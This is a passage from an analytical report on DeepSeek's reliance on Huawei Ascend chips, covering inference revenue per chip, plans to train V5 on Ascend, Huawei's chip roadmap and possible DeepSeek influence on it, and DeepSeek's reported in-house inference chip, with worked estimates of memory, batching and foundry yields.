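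Other companies may not match these results, because their users may repeat themselves less and because DeepSeek kept its cache-management code private in October. The December release covers memory management more broadly, but the published accounts don't make clear whether it includes that code. Phoenix's headline gives 138 tokens a second as the output of a single card, but that figure is for one request, and a card works on many at once.

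Revenue per chip is the best measure for comparing Huawei with Nvidia. In October, DeepSeek put its revenue at $38 per GPU an hour, apparently on Blackwell chips, which is a little over twice the Ascend figure of about $17. Both figures use off-peak prices. Blackwell's memory is also twice as fast as the 950DT's, which suggests that DeepSeek's software uses both chips about equally well. The two revenue figures come from different weeks and perhaps different kinds of requests, but the gap is much smaller than in Liang's estimate of four Huawei cards for one of Nvidia's.

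At 117.9 yuan an hour, a 950DT would earn back its price of 250,000 yuan in 88 days. This calculation is too generous because it leaves out electricity, other equipment and staff, and assumes the chip is always as busy as it was in those two hours. DeepSeek also calculated the revenue from its price list, so the figure may count free use of its chat app as revenue. At that rate, only about 800 chips would earn DeepSeek's reported January to July revenue of 475 million yuan over the same period. DeepSeek would need far more paying customers to run 160,000 chips profitably.

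The snapshot is also the first public evidence that DeepSeek is using 950DTs. It doesn't show how many DeepSeek has, or whether the company owns or rents them.

### The plan to train V5

Liang has told investors that training on Chinese chips is one of the company's biggest bets and "must succeed", according to The Information's September report, which Leiphone cites. DeepSeek was training a 2-trillion-parameter model and wanted to reach 8 trillion later, according to Phoenix's *DeepSeek V4.1 Pro或为2万亿参数* (2026), which cites the same report.

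On November 3, STAR Market Daily reported that DeepSeek planned to pretrain V5 on Ascend chips, citing several people in the supply chain. Neither that report nor TechNode's English summary, *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026), specified which Ascend chip or gave a date. 金融界's *DeepSeekV5被曝计划采用华为昇腾950训练，项目指向2027年落地* (2026), a brief labeled as AI-generated, cites the outlet Caiwen (财闻) for the claims that V5 will use the Ascend 950 as its main training chip and that the project should be completed in 2027. Li (2026), in *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027*, gives the same chip and year.

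The plan to use Ascend is therefore better supported than the choice of chip or the date. The 950 is still the most likely chip, because DeepSeek wrote its September components for it. October's reports that pretraining on the 950DT could begin by the end of 2026 would also fit a model that appears in 2027. They are harder to reconcile with Bloomberg's source, who said in September that DeepSeek had no current plan to train on the 950DT. DeepSeek may have changed its mind once the training kernels worked, or the source may not have known about the plan. As of early December, no one had reported that training had started.

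Huawei reported in 2025 that it had trained a Pangu model with 718 billion parameters on about 6,000 of its own Ascend chips. Large-scale pretraining on Ascend is therefore possible, at least for the company that makes the chips, although STAR Market Daily wrote that a successful DeepSeek run would be the first proof that a leading Chinese model can be pretrained on Chinese hardware. DeepSeek would have to pretrain a larger model at a competitive cost, and the model would have to be good enough to keep up with those of rivals that use Nvidia chips.

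The number of chips may not be the main obstacle. Phoenix published an estimate that a model with 2 trillion parameters needs 50 to 60 trillion tokens of training text. If V5 were that size and used 50 billion parameters for each token, training it on 50 trillion tokens would take about 15 trillion trillion operations. The 950DT can do about 1 petaflop of 8-bit arithmetic, and V3's training used about 17 percent of the H800's maximum. At the same efficiency, the 16,000 cards that Huawei could reportedly offer DeepSeek would finish training V5 in about two months. The cards might well be less efficient at first, and DeepSeek could not use them to serve customers during training.

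Shan and Patel call Huawei's software mature and expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on it by 2028, or even 2027. But the hardware tests they describe used a single 950PR, so the results can't show how thousands of 950DTs would behave in a long training run.

DeepSeek could also split training between Huawei's and Nvidia's chips. Much of post-training is now reinforcement learning, in which a model writes many answers and learns from the better ones. Writing the answers is inference, which Huawei's chips already do well, so DeepSeek could use them for that and keep pretraining on Nvidia's chips if Ascend fails again. A V5 "trained on Ascend" would therefore not necessarily show that DeepSeek can do without Nvidia.

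## Huawei engineers at DeepSeek and the design of the next chips

In October 2026, news reports said that DeepSeek was helping to shape Huawei's future chips and that Huawei engineers were working long-term in DeepSeek's offices. The two companies have said publicly that they develop software and systems together. Neither has confirmed that DeepSeek influences the chips' design, and the reports that it does rely on unnamed sources.

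### How the story spread

The earliest account is The Information's *How DeepSeek Is Shaping Huawei's AI Chips*, published on or before October 20. Two people familiar with the matter told the outlet that DeepSeek was working closely with Huawei to shape the design of Huawei's future AI chips. According to the article's public summary, this could help China build leading models without Nvidia's technology. Hess (2026) relayed the story for DIGITIMES on October 20 in *DeepSeek-Huawei chip co-design could shift AI training away from Nvidia*, adding that the two companies reportedly have a closer relationship than a typical supplier and customer.

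Dongcha Beating reported in an October 22 commentary that Huawei had stationed engineers in DeepSeek's offices for the long term. It said the engineers were incorporating needs DeepSeek had discovered during training into the design of the next generation of chips, and that Huawei planned to reserve most of the first 960DTs for DeepSeek.

The commentary attributes none of this to a named outlet, and The Information's article isn't among its twelve references. But that article is the most likely origin of these details too, because The Information tagged it with the 950DT, the 960DT, TileLang and Peking University, where TileLang began. If so, everything may come from the same two people, and the later articles add no independent support.

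DeepSeek and Huawei both benefit from the story that they work closely together. Dongcha Beating reports that DeepSeek is preparing to list on Shanghai's STAR Market and could file by the end of 2026. Close ties to a Chinese chipmaker would probably please the regulators. Huawei wants buyers to believe that its chips can replace Nvidia's.

Huawei plausibly has engineers at DeepSeek. SiliconANGLE (2025) and others reported that Huawei sent a team in 2025 to help with the R2 training run, and chipmakers often place engineers with large customers. But the engineers may only be fixing software, and it is much harder for outsiders to check the more important claim that what they learn changes Huawei's next chip.

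### What the companies have confirmed

The public evidence of joint work covers software and whole systems. Chow and Chen reported in the *South China Morning Post* that hours after DeepSeek released V4 in April, Huawei engineers explained in a livestream how they had adapted the 950PR, the 950DT and Huawei's CANN software to the model. The engineers could hardly have done that work in a few hours, so DeepSeek probably shared details of the model in advance.

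According to *国芯训练国模！DeepSeek下一代大模型计划用昇腾芯片训练* (财联社 [Cailian Press], 2026), in September Huawei contributed the SuperPoD Flex system and the UBL128 network design, which it had defined together with DeepSeek. It also opened its chips' low-level instructions to the developers of TileLang. The joint system is meant to handle long texts with less delay, more output and lower cost, and to scale to clusters of 10,000 chips, according to *DeepSeek被曝将采购16万颗华为昇腾950DT* (华侨网 [Huaqiaowang], 2026).

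DeepSeek has also adapted its models to Huawei's chips. China AI Dispatch's *The Co-Design* quotes SemiAnalysis as finding that V4's architecture was "in part co-designed for Huawei Ascend inference". The newsletter takes this to mean that Huawei's hardware shaped V4's attention mechanism, number formats and expert traffic from the start, which is a considerably stronger claim than the one it quotes. Adapting a model to a chip is easier than the reverse, because DeepSeek can change a model's architecture within months, while Huawei needs years to change a chip's.

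### When a chip design stops changing

An advanced chip typically takes about three years from the first plans to the first sales, and a model developer can influence less of the design as the work proceeds. The times below are rough industry norms, not Huawei's own schedule.

| Stage | Time before first sales | What a model developer can still influence |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | 2–3 years | Number formats, mix of circuits, cache sizes, number of links |
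| Detailed design and testing in simulation | 1–2 years | Small additions, such as an extra instruction or a more precise adder |
| Tape-out, manufacture and test chips | 6–12 months | Amount of memory, grades of chip, fixes for serious faults |
| System design | 3–12 months | Chips per cabinet, cabling, switches, cooling |
| Software | Before and after launch | Compilers, libraries, access to low-level instructions |

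Number formats are among the earliest decisions in chip design. A chip gains speed from 4-bit numbers only if it has circuits that multiply them. On a chip without those circuits, software can store a model's numbers in 4 bits each and convert them to 8 bits before each calculation, which saves memory but doesn't reduce the arithmetic.

A chip maker can decide fairly late how much memory to attach to a processor, though the processor's connections limit which kinds of memory it can use and how fast. Huawei's 950PR and 950DT, for example, share a processor design but use different memory and serve different stages of inference.

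The ports that connect a chip to other chips are part of the processor, so engineers also decide their number and speed early. They can choose later how cables and switches join those ports. UBL128 is one of these later choices, so DeepSeek could help define it for a chip whose processor Huawei had already finished.

Huawei can change a chip's software throughout the chip's life. For example, if a chip has a useful instruction that Huawei kept for its own programmers, Huawei can give DeepSeek access to it without altering the hardware. This is probably the quickest way for a Huawei engineer in DeepSeek's office to solve a problem.

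### Whether DeepSeek could have shaped the 960DT

Huawei's rotating chairman, David Wang, announced on September 17, 2026, that the 960DT would launch in the first quarter of 2027 and the 960PR in the third, according to AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026). Dongcha Beating gave the same date for the 960DT, but its report came five weeks after Huawei's announcement, so the match does not show whether DeepSeek will get most of the chips.

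Peddie notes in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (2026) that the training version of the 960 will arrive three quarters earlier than planned. The table compares Huawei's plans from its last two annual conferences. It uses Converge Digest's list for 2025 and HardverFokusz.hu's *Huawei* (2026) for the chips due last.

| Chip | Launch as planned in September 2025 | Launch as planned in September 2026 |
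|---|---|---|
| 960DT | Late 2027, as a single Ascend 960 | First quarter of 2027 |
| 960PR | Late 2027, as a single Ascend 960 | Third quarter of 2027 |
| 970 | Fourth quarter of 2028 | 2028 |
| 980 | Not yet announced | 2029 |

A foundry takes at least about three months to process an advanced wafer, and packaging and testing take several more weeks. To sell 960DTs by March 2027, Huawei had to start the wafers by about autumn 2026. It would normally test sample chips before that, which puts the tape-out in the first half of 2026 or earlier. By October, when the reports appeared, Huawei's engineers at DeepSeek could not have changed the processor without delaying it.

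Earlier feedback, from DeepSeek's failed R2 run, could have influenced the 960DT's design. The run had failed by August 2025, at least 17 months before the chip's launch, and Huawei was probably still working on the details then. Huawei might have added an instruction or corrected a weakness that the run exposed. But in September 2025 it published the expected performance of a complete 960 system, so it had already settled the broad architecture.

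Those figures also suggest that the 960 is closer to a scaled-up 950 than to a new design. Converge Digest lists 30 exaflops of 8-bit arithmetic for 15,488 chips, or about 1.9 petaflops each, roughly twice the 950's speed. Memory also doubles, to 288 gigabytes. Huawei has also moved the launch forward by nine months, which would be unusual if it were redesigning the chip for a customer.

DeepSeek may have had more influence on the order of the launches. With the 950, Huawei sold the cheaper PR version first and the DT months later. With the 960, it has split one planned chip into two and put the training version first, which is what DeepSeek needs for its next models. Huawei could make such a change late because it affects memory and production more than circuits. But no report credits DeepSeek with the change, and every other company that wants to train on Ascend would have asked for it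 too.

DeepSeek has far more room to influence the later chips. The 970 is about two years from launch, so requests from autumn 2026 could still affect its details. The 980 is the first chip whose architecture DeepSeek could help define from the start. Dongcha Beating's phrase "next generation of chips" could refer to any of the three, but given this timetable, the 970 and 980 fit much better than the 960DT.

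### What DeepSeek wants from hardware

DeepSeek has published much of what it wants from future chips. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*, a May 2025 paper, describes the limits the company's engineers ran into on Nvidia's H800 and recommends design changes. The technical report on V4 makes further proposals. Both address chipmakers in general, but DeepSeek's staff would probably tell Huawei much the same in private.

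DeepSeek divides 8-bit numbers into groups and gives each group a scaling factor, so that a few bits can cover a wide range of values. The H800's matrix circuits can't apply these factors, so the chip must repeatedly move partial results to slower general-purpose circuits. DeepSeek asked for matrix circuits that apply the factors themselves and add up long sums more precisely.

The 950DT seems to meet the scaling half of this request. Its formats include MXFP8 and MXFP4, according to TrendForce. In both, each group of 32 numbers shares a scaling factor that the hardware applies. Huawei didn't specify in its announcements how precisely the chip adds up the products of 8-bit numbers. The MX formats come from an open standard that Nvidia, AMD and other companies published in 2023, so Huawei had good reason to support them even without this request.

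In DeepSeek's H800 clusters, data could move about four times as fast between chips in the same server as between chips in different servers. DeepSeek therefore trained V3 to send each token to experts in no more than four servers. Its engineers asked for a single network connecting chips within and across servers, and for a separate processor to run it, so that they would no longer have to reserve computing cores for moving data.

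Huawei's UnifiedBus closely matches the single network, because it uses the same protocol inside a cabinet and between cabinets. Huawei didn't need DeepSeek's advice for this either, since by the summer of 2025 it was already showing the CloudMatrix 384, which joins 384 older Ascend chips into one system. As for the separate processor, Shan and Patel found small general-purpose cores inside each 950PR. These could take over some of the data movement, but it isn't clear that they do.

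**A better balance between arithmetic and links.** The V4 report gives a rule for how fast the links need to be. Each token is a list of *h* numbers, and each expert has an inner layer of *d* numbers. An expert has three matrices of *h* × *d* parameters, and each parameter takes two operations, so one token needs 6*hd* operations. The token travels to the expert in 8-bit form and returns in 16-bit form, for a total of 3*h* bytes. That is 2*d* operations for every byte sent.

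V4-Pro's experts have an inner layer 3,072 wide, so the chip does 6,144 operations per byte communicated. If a chip's arithmetic speed divided by its link speed is below that number, it can do all of the communication while the arithmetic runs, and faster links bring little benefit. DeepSeek urged chipmakers to aim for this balance point rather than keep adding bandwidth.

The 950DT does about 1,000 trillion operations a second and has 2 terabytes a second of link bandwidth, or 500 operations per byte. Its links are therefore about twelve times as fast as the rule requires, or six times if Huawei's bandwidth figure counts both directions together. Even a 960DT that did twice as many operations a second with no faster links would be well within the limit.

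Huawei has good reasons to exceed the rule, which covers only the traffic between experts and ignores the delay on each message. Training also sends corrections between chips, and Huawei needs fast links because it joins so many weak chips together. But Huawei exceeds the rule by a factor of twelve, and it would be useful for DeepSeek to tell Huawei that some of the chip area and power it uses for links might be better used for arithmetic or memory. So far, however, Huawei's plans for the 980 emphasize data exchange between accelerators, according to HardverFokusz.hu.

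Memory chips usually correct their own small errors, but a faulty arithmetic circuit can return a wrong number without warning. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* recommends that chipmakers build in stronger checks, such as checksums, and give customers tools to find failing hardware. Huawei has described how it detects broken optical links, but it has not announced a comparable check for arithmetic.

If Huawei's engineers really are collecting problems from DeepSeek's training runs, this one is probably high on the list. A future Ascend chip with such checks, or with a lower ratio of link speed to arithmetic, would be better evidence of DeepSeek's influence than anything in the current designs. Huawei chose the current features that match DeepSeek's requests either before the two companies worked closely together or for reasons that would have applied without DeepSeek.

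### The first 960DTs

The 960DT would suit DeepSeek's plans for larger models. Just storing the 8-trillion-parameter model that DeepSeek reportedly wants to build, at one byte per parameter, would take 28 of the new chips, compared with 56 of the 144-gigabyte 950DTs or 84 of the 96-gigabyte version.

Huawei designed the 960's full system, the Atlas 960E SuperPoD, to train and run models of up to 10 trillion parameters, according to *Huawei Connect 2026* (Li, 2026). The system uses near-packaged optics, which means the parts that turn electrical signals into light sit right beside the chip package. In most systems, these parts are in plug-in modules at the edge of the circuit board. The shorter electrical path saves power and makes fast signals easier to send, but technicians can't replace a faulty part as easily.

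DeepSeek will reportedly get most of the first output, but the report gives no number of chips, and the first output could be small. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make about 320,000 950DTs in 2026, each with 96 gigabytes of memory. The same amount of memory would be enough for only about 107,000 960DTs in a year, even if Huawei stopped making 950DTs. The 960DT may also need faster memory than Chinese suppliers can yet make in volume. DeepSeek's share might therefore be a few thousand chips, or perhaps a few tens of thousands.

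Even 10,000 would be useful, because they would have about as much arithmetic power as 20,000 950DTs, more than the 16,000 cards that Huawei could reportedly offer DeepSeek in October. DeepSeek would have to install them in rented halls or at an existing site, because its own buildings in Ulanqab won't be ready before late 2027.

The promise also complicates the order for 160,000 950DTs. Each 960DT uses as much memory as two or three 950DTs, so Huawei can't speed up production of one without slowing the other unless memory production grows. If the order takes more than a year to fill, DeepSeek would receive many of its 950DTs after better chips had gone on sale. It may want to exchange part of the order for 960DTs, but the contract hasn't been published, so nobody outside the two companies knows whether it can.

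Huawei has a technical reason to serve DeepSeek first. New chips usually have faults that appear only under heavy use, and DeepSeek's engineers know the low-level software well enough to find them. Huawei could then fix these faults within days because its own staff work in the same office. As the first customer, DeepSeek gets the newest chips but also has to deal with many of their faults.

### What the two companies stand to gain and lose

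Shan and Patel describe the relationship as a trade in which Huawei needs a leading AI lab to prove its hardware, and DeepSeek, which has the models, needs computing power it can't buy. Their description leaves out other companies that train models on Chinese chips. According to Huaqiaowang, the delivery company Meituan said in June that it had trained its LongCat-2.0 model from scratch on 50,000 Chinese accelerators. Bloomberg reported in July that Zhipu was using Chinese chips to train its models at a data center with a planned capacity of about one gigawatt.

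Huaqiaowang doesn't say who made those chips. If Huawei made some of them, it can also learn from other labs what goes wrong in training. Cailian Press's view is that a DeepSeek run would be the first proof that a leading Chinese model can be pretrained on Chinese hardware. Meituan's claim casts doubt on that if LongCat counts as a leading model.

DeepSeek can offer Huawei free software that thousands of programmers are likely to use, which few other customers can do. Wang said in September that Huawei's AI chip ecosystem had 5,270 monthly active developers. Nvidia counts millions of registered developers, and although many are probably inactive, the gap is enormous. Each kernel that DeepSeek publishes for Ascend saves other companies from writing their own.

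Huawei risks adapting a chip too closely to one lab's ideas. A feature requested today would appear in a product in 2028 or 2029 and would have to remain useful for several years after that, but DeepSeek substantially changed its attention mechanism between V3 and V4, in less than a year and a half. Huawei would be wise to accept requests that help most large models, such as error checks, and to leave DeepSeek's more unusual needs to software.

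Huawei also has to keep its other customers happy, and giving one fairly small buyer most of a new product would annoy companies that spend far more. Wang said Huawei had shipped more than 1,000 supernodes, its name for systems of many linked chips, to over 370 customers. Liu, in *DeepSeek's New AI Model Will Be a Victory for Huawei*, reported before V4's release that Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent had ordered hundreds of thousands of Huawei chips. Phoenix's *国产替代NVIDIA加速！DeepSeek要打造最大昇腾集群* (2026) adds that Huawei wants to export a small number of chips despite the shortage.

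Those companies can't easily leave Huawei. It is ByteDance's largest Chinese chip supplier, ahead of Cambricon and Iluvatar CoreX, according to TrendForce, and the memory shortage also affects smaller chipmakers. They would also benefit from some of DeepSeek's work, since many of them run its models for their own customers. But once supply improves, a buyer that had to wait for the 960DT would have a good reason to order elsewhere.

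The main risk for DeepSeek is its dependence on Huawei. Huawei raised the 950DT's price sharply while DeepSeek was planning its order, and DeepSeek has little bargaining power because it has few other legal sources of powerful chips. A delay at Huawei or its foundry could delay V5. Huawei also develops its own Pangu models and sells DeepSeek's models through its cloud service, so the Huawei engineers who see DeepSeek's plans for future models work for a partial competitor.

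DeepSeek has taken some precautions. TileLang lets it keep much of its code when it changes chips, and it is still looking for Nvidia hardware. Capacity's *China's DeepSeek reportedly developing in-house AI chip to cut Nvidia, Huawei reliance* (2026) also describes DeepSeek's talks with foundry and memory companies about a chip of its own. That chip would make DeepSeek less dependent on Huawei's designs, but it would probably need the same scarce Chinese memory and manufacturing capacity as the Ascend chips DeepSeek is waiting for.

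## DeepSeek's own inference chip

Almost everything known about DeepSeek's own chip comes from one Reuters article, *Exclusive-China's DeepSeek developing its own AI chip, sources say* (2026), published on July 7. Three unnamed people told Reuters that DeepSeek was developing a chip to run finished models, not to train new ones. They said the work was at an early stage and that the company was talking to chip-design, foundry and memory firms. One of them said the project had begun about a year earlier. Two said DeepSeek had recently hired more chip-design engineers without advertising the jobs. DeepSeek did not respond to Reuters.

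### A project at an early stage

The chip's purpose and early stage are the best-supported details because all three sources gave them. Only one source gave the start date, which doesn't quite fit an older report. In February 2025, DIGITIMES reported that DeepSeek had begun a major drive to recruit semiconductor experts, according to TweakTown's *DeepSeek is rumored to be working on in-house AI chips*. The two reports could both be right if the hiring began months before the design work, or if a first attempt stalled.

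On June 25, 2026, DeepSeek advertised 33 jobs, ranging from compilers to data center planning. *平头哥花八年走通的路，DeepSeek打算怎么走* (AI超维度 [AI Chaoweidu], 2026), a commentary that Huxiu republished, found no chip design jobs among them. Their absence would be consistent with either private hiring or a chip design team that barely exists.

AI Chaoweidu also wrote, without giving a source, that 60 to 70 percent of the June funding would go to computing infrastructure and that the plans for the money explicitly included a chip.

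Nobody has reported who leads the chip team, how many people it has, which companies will help DeepSeek design and make the chip, what memory it will use or when it should be ready. Nobody has reported a tape-out, when the finished design is sent to the foundry. A tape-out by July was very unlikely, because engineers fit a detailed design to one foundry's process and DeepSeek was still talking to foundries. Going from those talks to a finished design by early December would be extraordinarily fast. No new first-hand report seems to have appeared since July.

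Some later articles contain details that Reuters didn't report. Sohail (2026), in *DeepSeek Looks To Sidestep Huawei As It Begins In-House AI Chip Journey*, says DeepSeek will have to use SMIC's 7-nanometer process. The Reuters article Sohail cites doesn't mention this, though it is a sensible guess. Jon Peddie Research's *DeepSeek moves toward its own AI chip* suggests that companies such as Imagination Technologies, which licenses ready-made circuit designs, could benefit from projects like this, but no report names Imagination as a partner.

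### Why inference suits a custom chip

Nvidia and Huawei have to design chips for whatever their customers might run, including models that don't exist yet. DeepSeek knows its own models, so it could leave out everything they don't need. China AI Dispatch, in *the tell*, argues that a company builds an inference chip to control its recurring computing costs, not to beat Nvidia.

A first chip is also easier to build for inference than for training, because inference tolerates errors and hardware faults better. The software is more manageable too, because DeepSeek would need to support only a handful of models, while Nvidia has to support thousands.

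AI Chaoweidu cites unattributed industry estimates that inference takes up two thirds of all AI computing, and that a custom chip can cut the cost of inference by 40 to 60 percent compared with general-purpose GPUs. Savings that large probably depend on access to a good foundry, which DeepSeek may not have.

### Reading the prompt and writing the answer

The chip's arithmetic speed usually limits prefill, the phase in which the chip processes the prompt. The whole prompt is available from the start, so the chip can process thousands of tokens together and use each parameter many times after fetching it from memory.

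DeepSeek's published figures for V4.1 Flash fit this. The model uses 8 billion parameters to process each input token, which takes about 16 billion operations. DeepSeek reported 26,030 new input tokens a second per Ascend 950DT, or roughly 420 trillion operations a second. That is about 42 percent of the chip's announced maximum for 8-bit numbers, a respectable share for a real service.

Decode, which writes the answer, is slower because the model generates tokens one at a time, each depending on all the text before it. For each earlier token, the model uses a key, which helps determine how relevant that token is, and a value, which carries the information taken from it. The KV (key-value) cache stores these keys and values so the model doesn't have to recompute them at every step. This saves a great deal of arithmetic but uses more memory with every token.

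### A worked example with V4.1 Flash

V4.1 Flash has 552 billion parameters in its main network and uses 16 billion of them for each token it writes, according to the company's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026). At one byte per parameter, the whole network takes up 552 gigabytes. Storing it requires at least four chips with 144 gigabytes of memory each, or six with 96 gigabytes each. Either option leaves 24 gigabytes free.

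For every new token, the chip has to read the 16 billion active parameters, or 16 gigabytes. At the 950DT's memory speed of 4 terabytes a second, this takes 4 milliseconds, so one user can get at most 250 tokens a second. The arithmetic for each token takes only about 0.03 milliseconds at 1 petaflop, so the chip's arithmetic units are idle more than 99 percent of the time while it reads from memory.

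The calculation assumes one user, one token per pass through the model, memory running at full speed and no delay between chips. It also assumes the four chips take turns, each handling a quarter of the model's layers. If they worked on every layer together, all four would read their 4 gigabytes at the same time and the limit would rise to 1,000 tokens a second, before accounting for the time they spent exchanging results.

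The example also leaves out 196 billion parameters in a component called Engram, a set of lookup tables for short sequences of words. The model uses only a few rows for each token, and these can be identified in advance, so an operator can keep the tables in the server's ordinary memory.

One byte per parameter is too high an estimate for most of the network. *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash*, a guide from the makers of vLLM, a widely used program for running models, shows that the experts' parameters take up about half a byte each. Without Engram, the files total roughly 315 gigabytes, which fits on three of the larger chips. But the speed limit rises only to a little over 300 tokens a second, because about half of the 16 billion active parameters are outside the experts, and DeepSeek stores most of those at one byte each.

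In the December snapshot that Phoenix reported, each request received 137.9 tokens a second. This is 55 percent of the simple limit, but the two numbers measure different things. DeepSeek used a 128-chip system that served many people at once, and its small draft model lets the main model produce several tokens per pass. The benchmarks in vLLM's guide assume about 3.5 tokens per pass. At that rate, DeepSeek's chips would complete around 39 passes a second for each user, or one every 25 milliseconds.

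### What batching and a smaller cache change

Serving users in batches eases the memory limit because the chips can use each parameter they fetch for everyone in the batch. In a model that used all its parameters for every token, serving 64 users would require reading hardly more data from memory than serving one.

Small batches help DeepSeek's models less, because each token goes to only 6 of the 384 experts in a layer and different users' tokens need different experts. Each new user therefore makes the chip read more expert weights from memory, until the batch is so large that it needs nearly all the experts and further users add almost no reading.

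The size of the KV cache limits how large the batch can be. According to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*, the main part of the cache takes 890 bytes per token, about a quarter of what V4-Flash needed. A request of 98,440 tokens, the average in DeepSeek's snapshot, takes 88 megabytes, so the 24 gigabytes left over in the example hold about 274 such requests. With V4-Flash's cache, they would hold 68. DeepSeek's first model needed 437 times as much per token as V4.1 Flash, so a single request of this length would have taken 38 gigabytes and not fitted.

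The table uses the four chips from the example, one byte per parameter, and tokens that choose their experts at random.

| Users in the batch | Parameters read per step | Tokens a second for each user | Total tokens a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 GB | 250 | 250 |
| 8 | 72 GB | 56 | 445 |
| 68 (with V4-Flash's cache) | 365 GB | 11 | 745 |
| 274 (with V4.1 Flash's cache) | 545 GB | 7 | 2,010 |

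The smaller cache multiplies total output by 2.7 but doesn't make individual answers arrive sooner. All the speeds would be up to four times as high if the chips worked together on every layer.

Seven tokens a second is too slow for a coding agent, so DeepSeek spreads the model over many more chips. With 128 chips, each one holds about 4.3 gigabytes of parameters, which it can read in about a millisecond, and has nearly all its memory free for caches. This lets DeepSeek process large batches and still answer quickly. It also creates a lot of traffic between the chips, so an inference chip for these models needs good links as well as fast memory.

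### What "model-optimized" could mean in silicon

Reuters' sources did not say how closely the chip would be tailored to DeepSeek's models. The idea that it would be comes mostly from later analysis. For example, Wency Chen (2026), in *Why Chinese AI labs like DeepSeek and Zhipu are looking beyond models*, lists fit with a particular model architecture and lower costs as attractions of custom chips.

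DeepSeek would most likely start with number formats, because it has repeatedly had to compromise on them. It developed a format called LogFMT that was more accurate than the usual 8-bit numbers, but Nvidia's chips had no circuits for it. According to AI Chaoweidu, converting numbers to LogFMT and back added 50 to 100 percent to the work, so DeepSeek couldn't use it. A chip with the right circuits could convert them with almost no extra work.

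DeepSeek made a similar compromise in V4.1 Flash. It chose a standard 4-bit format for the calculation that decides which earlier tokens matter because many kinds of chips support that format, although others were more accurate in its tests. The main KV cache uses a more accurate 4-bit format, but the chip has to expand the numbers before calculating with them. DeepSeek could avoid both problems with its own chip.

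DeepSeek has already persuaded other chipmakers to support a format it chose. In August 2025 it released V3.1 with scaling factors in the UE8M0 format, which can express only powers of two. Multiplying by a power of two only changes a number's exponent, so the circuits are small and simple. AI Chaoweidu reports that 15 Chinese chip companies adapted their products to UE8M0 within weeks and that efficiency rose more than 300 percent in some tests, but gives no baseline.

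A custom chip could also have circuits for choosing what to read from the KV cache. In most layers, V4.1 Flash scores earlier entries and uses only the best 512. One decoder layer scores the whole text and passes up to 16,384 candidates for later layers to choose from. GPUs are very good at multiplying large, regular matrices but less suited to sorting scores and collecting scattered entries. Dedicated circuits could do both while the rest of the chip does arithmetic.

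DeepSeek could also choose the chip's mix of memory, with fast memory for the experts and caches and a good connection to cheap memory for the Engram tables, which take up about 197 gigabytes. Or it could build separate chips for prefill and decode, as Huawei does. No report says which phase DeepSeek has in mind, but a prefill chip could do without HBM and would be considerably easier to make in China.

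### Models change faster than chips

DeepSeek released V4 in April 2026 with two ways of shortening its cache, the model's record of a text. One combined every 4 tokens into a single entry, and the other combined every 128. AI Chaoweidu noted in July that no existing chip was built for these methods. Two months later DeepSeek dropped them in V4.1 Flash, which combines at most two tokens, shares one cache among many layers and uses a different kind of draft model.

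DeepSeek (2026) announced on September 10 that it was retiring V4-Flash and that, from September 14, it would send all V4-Pro requests to V4.1 Flash until V4.1-Pro was ready. If DeepSeek's engineers had started designing circuits for V4's 128-token method in April, the company would have stopped offering V4 long before they had a chip to test.

Other features have lasted longer. DeepSeek has used mixture-of-experts layers since before V3, UE8M0 scaling since V3.1, and a scoring step that selects earlier tokens since V3.2. A cautious designer would build circuits for these and leave the rest to software. That chip would be less risky, but it would also be more like an ordinary AI chip and save less.

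DeepSeek could also restrict its model designs to suit the chip. This would be an odd choice for a company whose founder says he cares only about making models more intelligent, and whose recent cost savings have come largely from changing its models' architecture. For example, it cut the KV cache by three quarters in five months without new hardware.

### Cost, foundry and memory

Money is the smallest obstacle. AI Chaoweidu puts the development cost at more than $400 million, or about 2.7 billion yuan, and doubts that DeepSeek's own services could justify it. That doubt seems overdone, because if each chip saved DeepSeek 125,000 yuan, half the September price of a 950DT, about 22,000 chips would cover the cost, and DeepSeek reportedly wants 160,000 chips from Huawei. A single tape-out on an advanced process costs from tens of millions of yuan to more than 100 million, according to the same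 article. If the first samples had a serious fault, DeepSeek would have to pay for another tape-out and wait several more months.

Finding a foundry is much harder. DeepSeek can't use TSMC for a competitive chip without a US license, and SMIC, the obvious alternative, lacks the extreme-ultraviolet machines that TSMC uses to print the finest patterns. SMIC has to print the same layer in several passes on older equipment, and each pass can introduce defects. The Next Web's *DeepSeek is reportedly designing its own AI chip to sidestep US curbs* describes SMIC's yield of working AI chips as still low.

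Low yields would favor a small chip, so DeepSeek could gain by leaving out circuits it doesn't need. If a standard 300-millimeter wafer holds 90 chips of 600 square millimeters and 30 percent of them work, it yields 27 working chips. The same wafer holds nearly 200 chips of half that size. With the same density of defects, about 55 percent of those would work, or around 108, which is twice as much working silicon. The 30 percent is only an illustration, because SMIC doesn't publish its yields.

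SMIC also makes Huawei's Ascend processors, and its advanced capacity is limited. Each wafer it processed for DeepSeek would mean one fewer for Huawei or another customer, perhaps one fewer for DeepSeek's own order from Huawei. The new chip would give China more computing power only if it did more work per wafer than an Ascend.

The shortage of HBM would affect DeepSeek's chip too. Cheaper memory is easier to get but slower. With memory running at 1 terabyte a second, the single user in the worked example would get at most 62 tokens a second instead of 250. DeepSeek could make up for some of the lost speed with 4-bit numbers, draft models and more chips per group.

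Zhidongxi, summarizing The Information, names SMIC and the memory maker CXMT as investors in DeepSeek's second round. Huxiu, citing Bloomberg, lists a fund linked to SMIC instead of the foundry itself. No report says that either company promised DeepSeek wafers or memory. The chip probably still came up in discussions, since DeepSeek was already talking to foundry and memory companies when the round began in July.

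### Alibaba's chips and OpenAI's

Alibaba set up its chip company, T-Head, in 2018. According to AI Chaoweidu, T-Head began with almost 300 people and more than a decade of chip designs from a company Alibaba had bought. TSMC made its chips on three successive processes, and Alibaba's cloud business used most of the early output. T-Head still needed nearly eight years to reach large-scale shipments.

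The eight years overstate how long a first chip takes, because T-Head released its Hanguang 800, an inference chip, in 2019. The next product on AI Chaoweidu's list, the Yitian 710 of 2021, is an ordinary server processor, so the three products weren't successive versions of one accelerator. Most of the time was spent turning an ability to design chips into a product that Alibaba could make and use in large numbers. DeepSeek would have to do this without TSMC or a cloud business to rent out spare chips. However, many companies run its free models and might buy a chip that runs them well.

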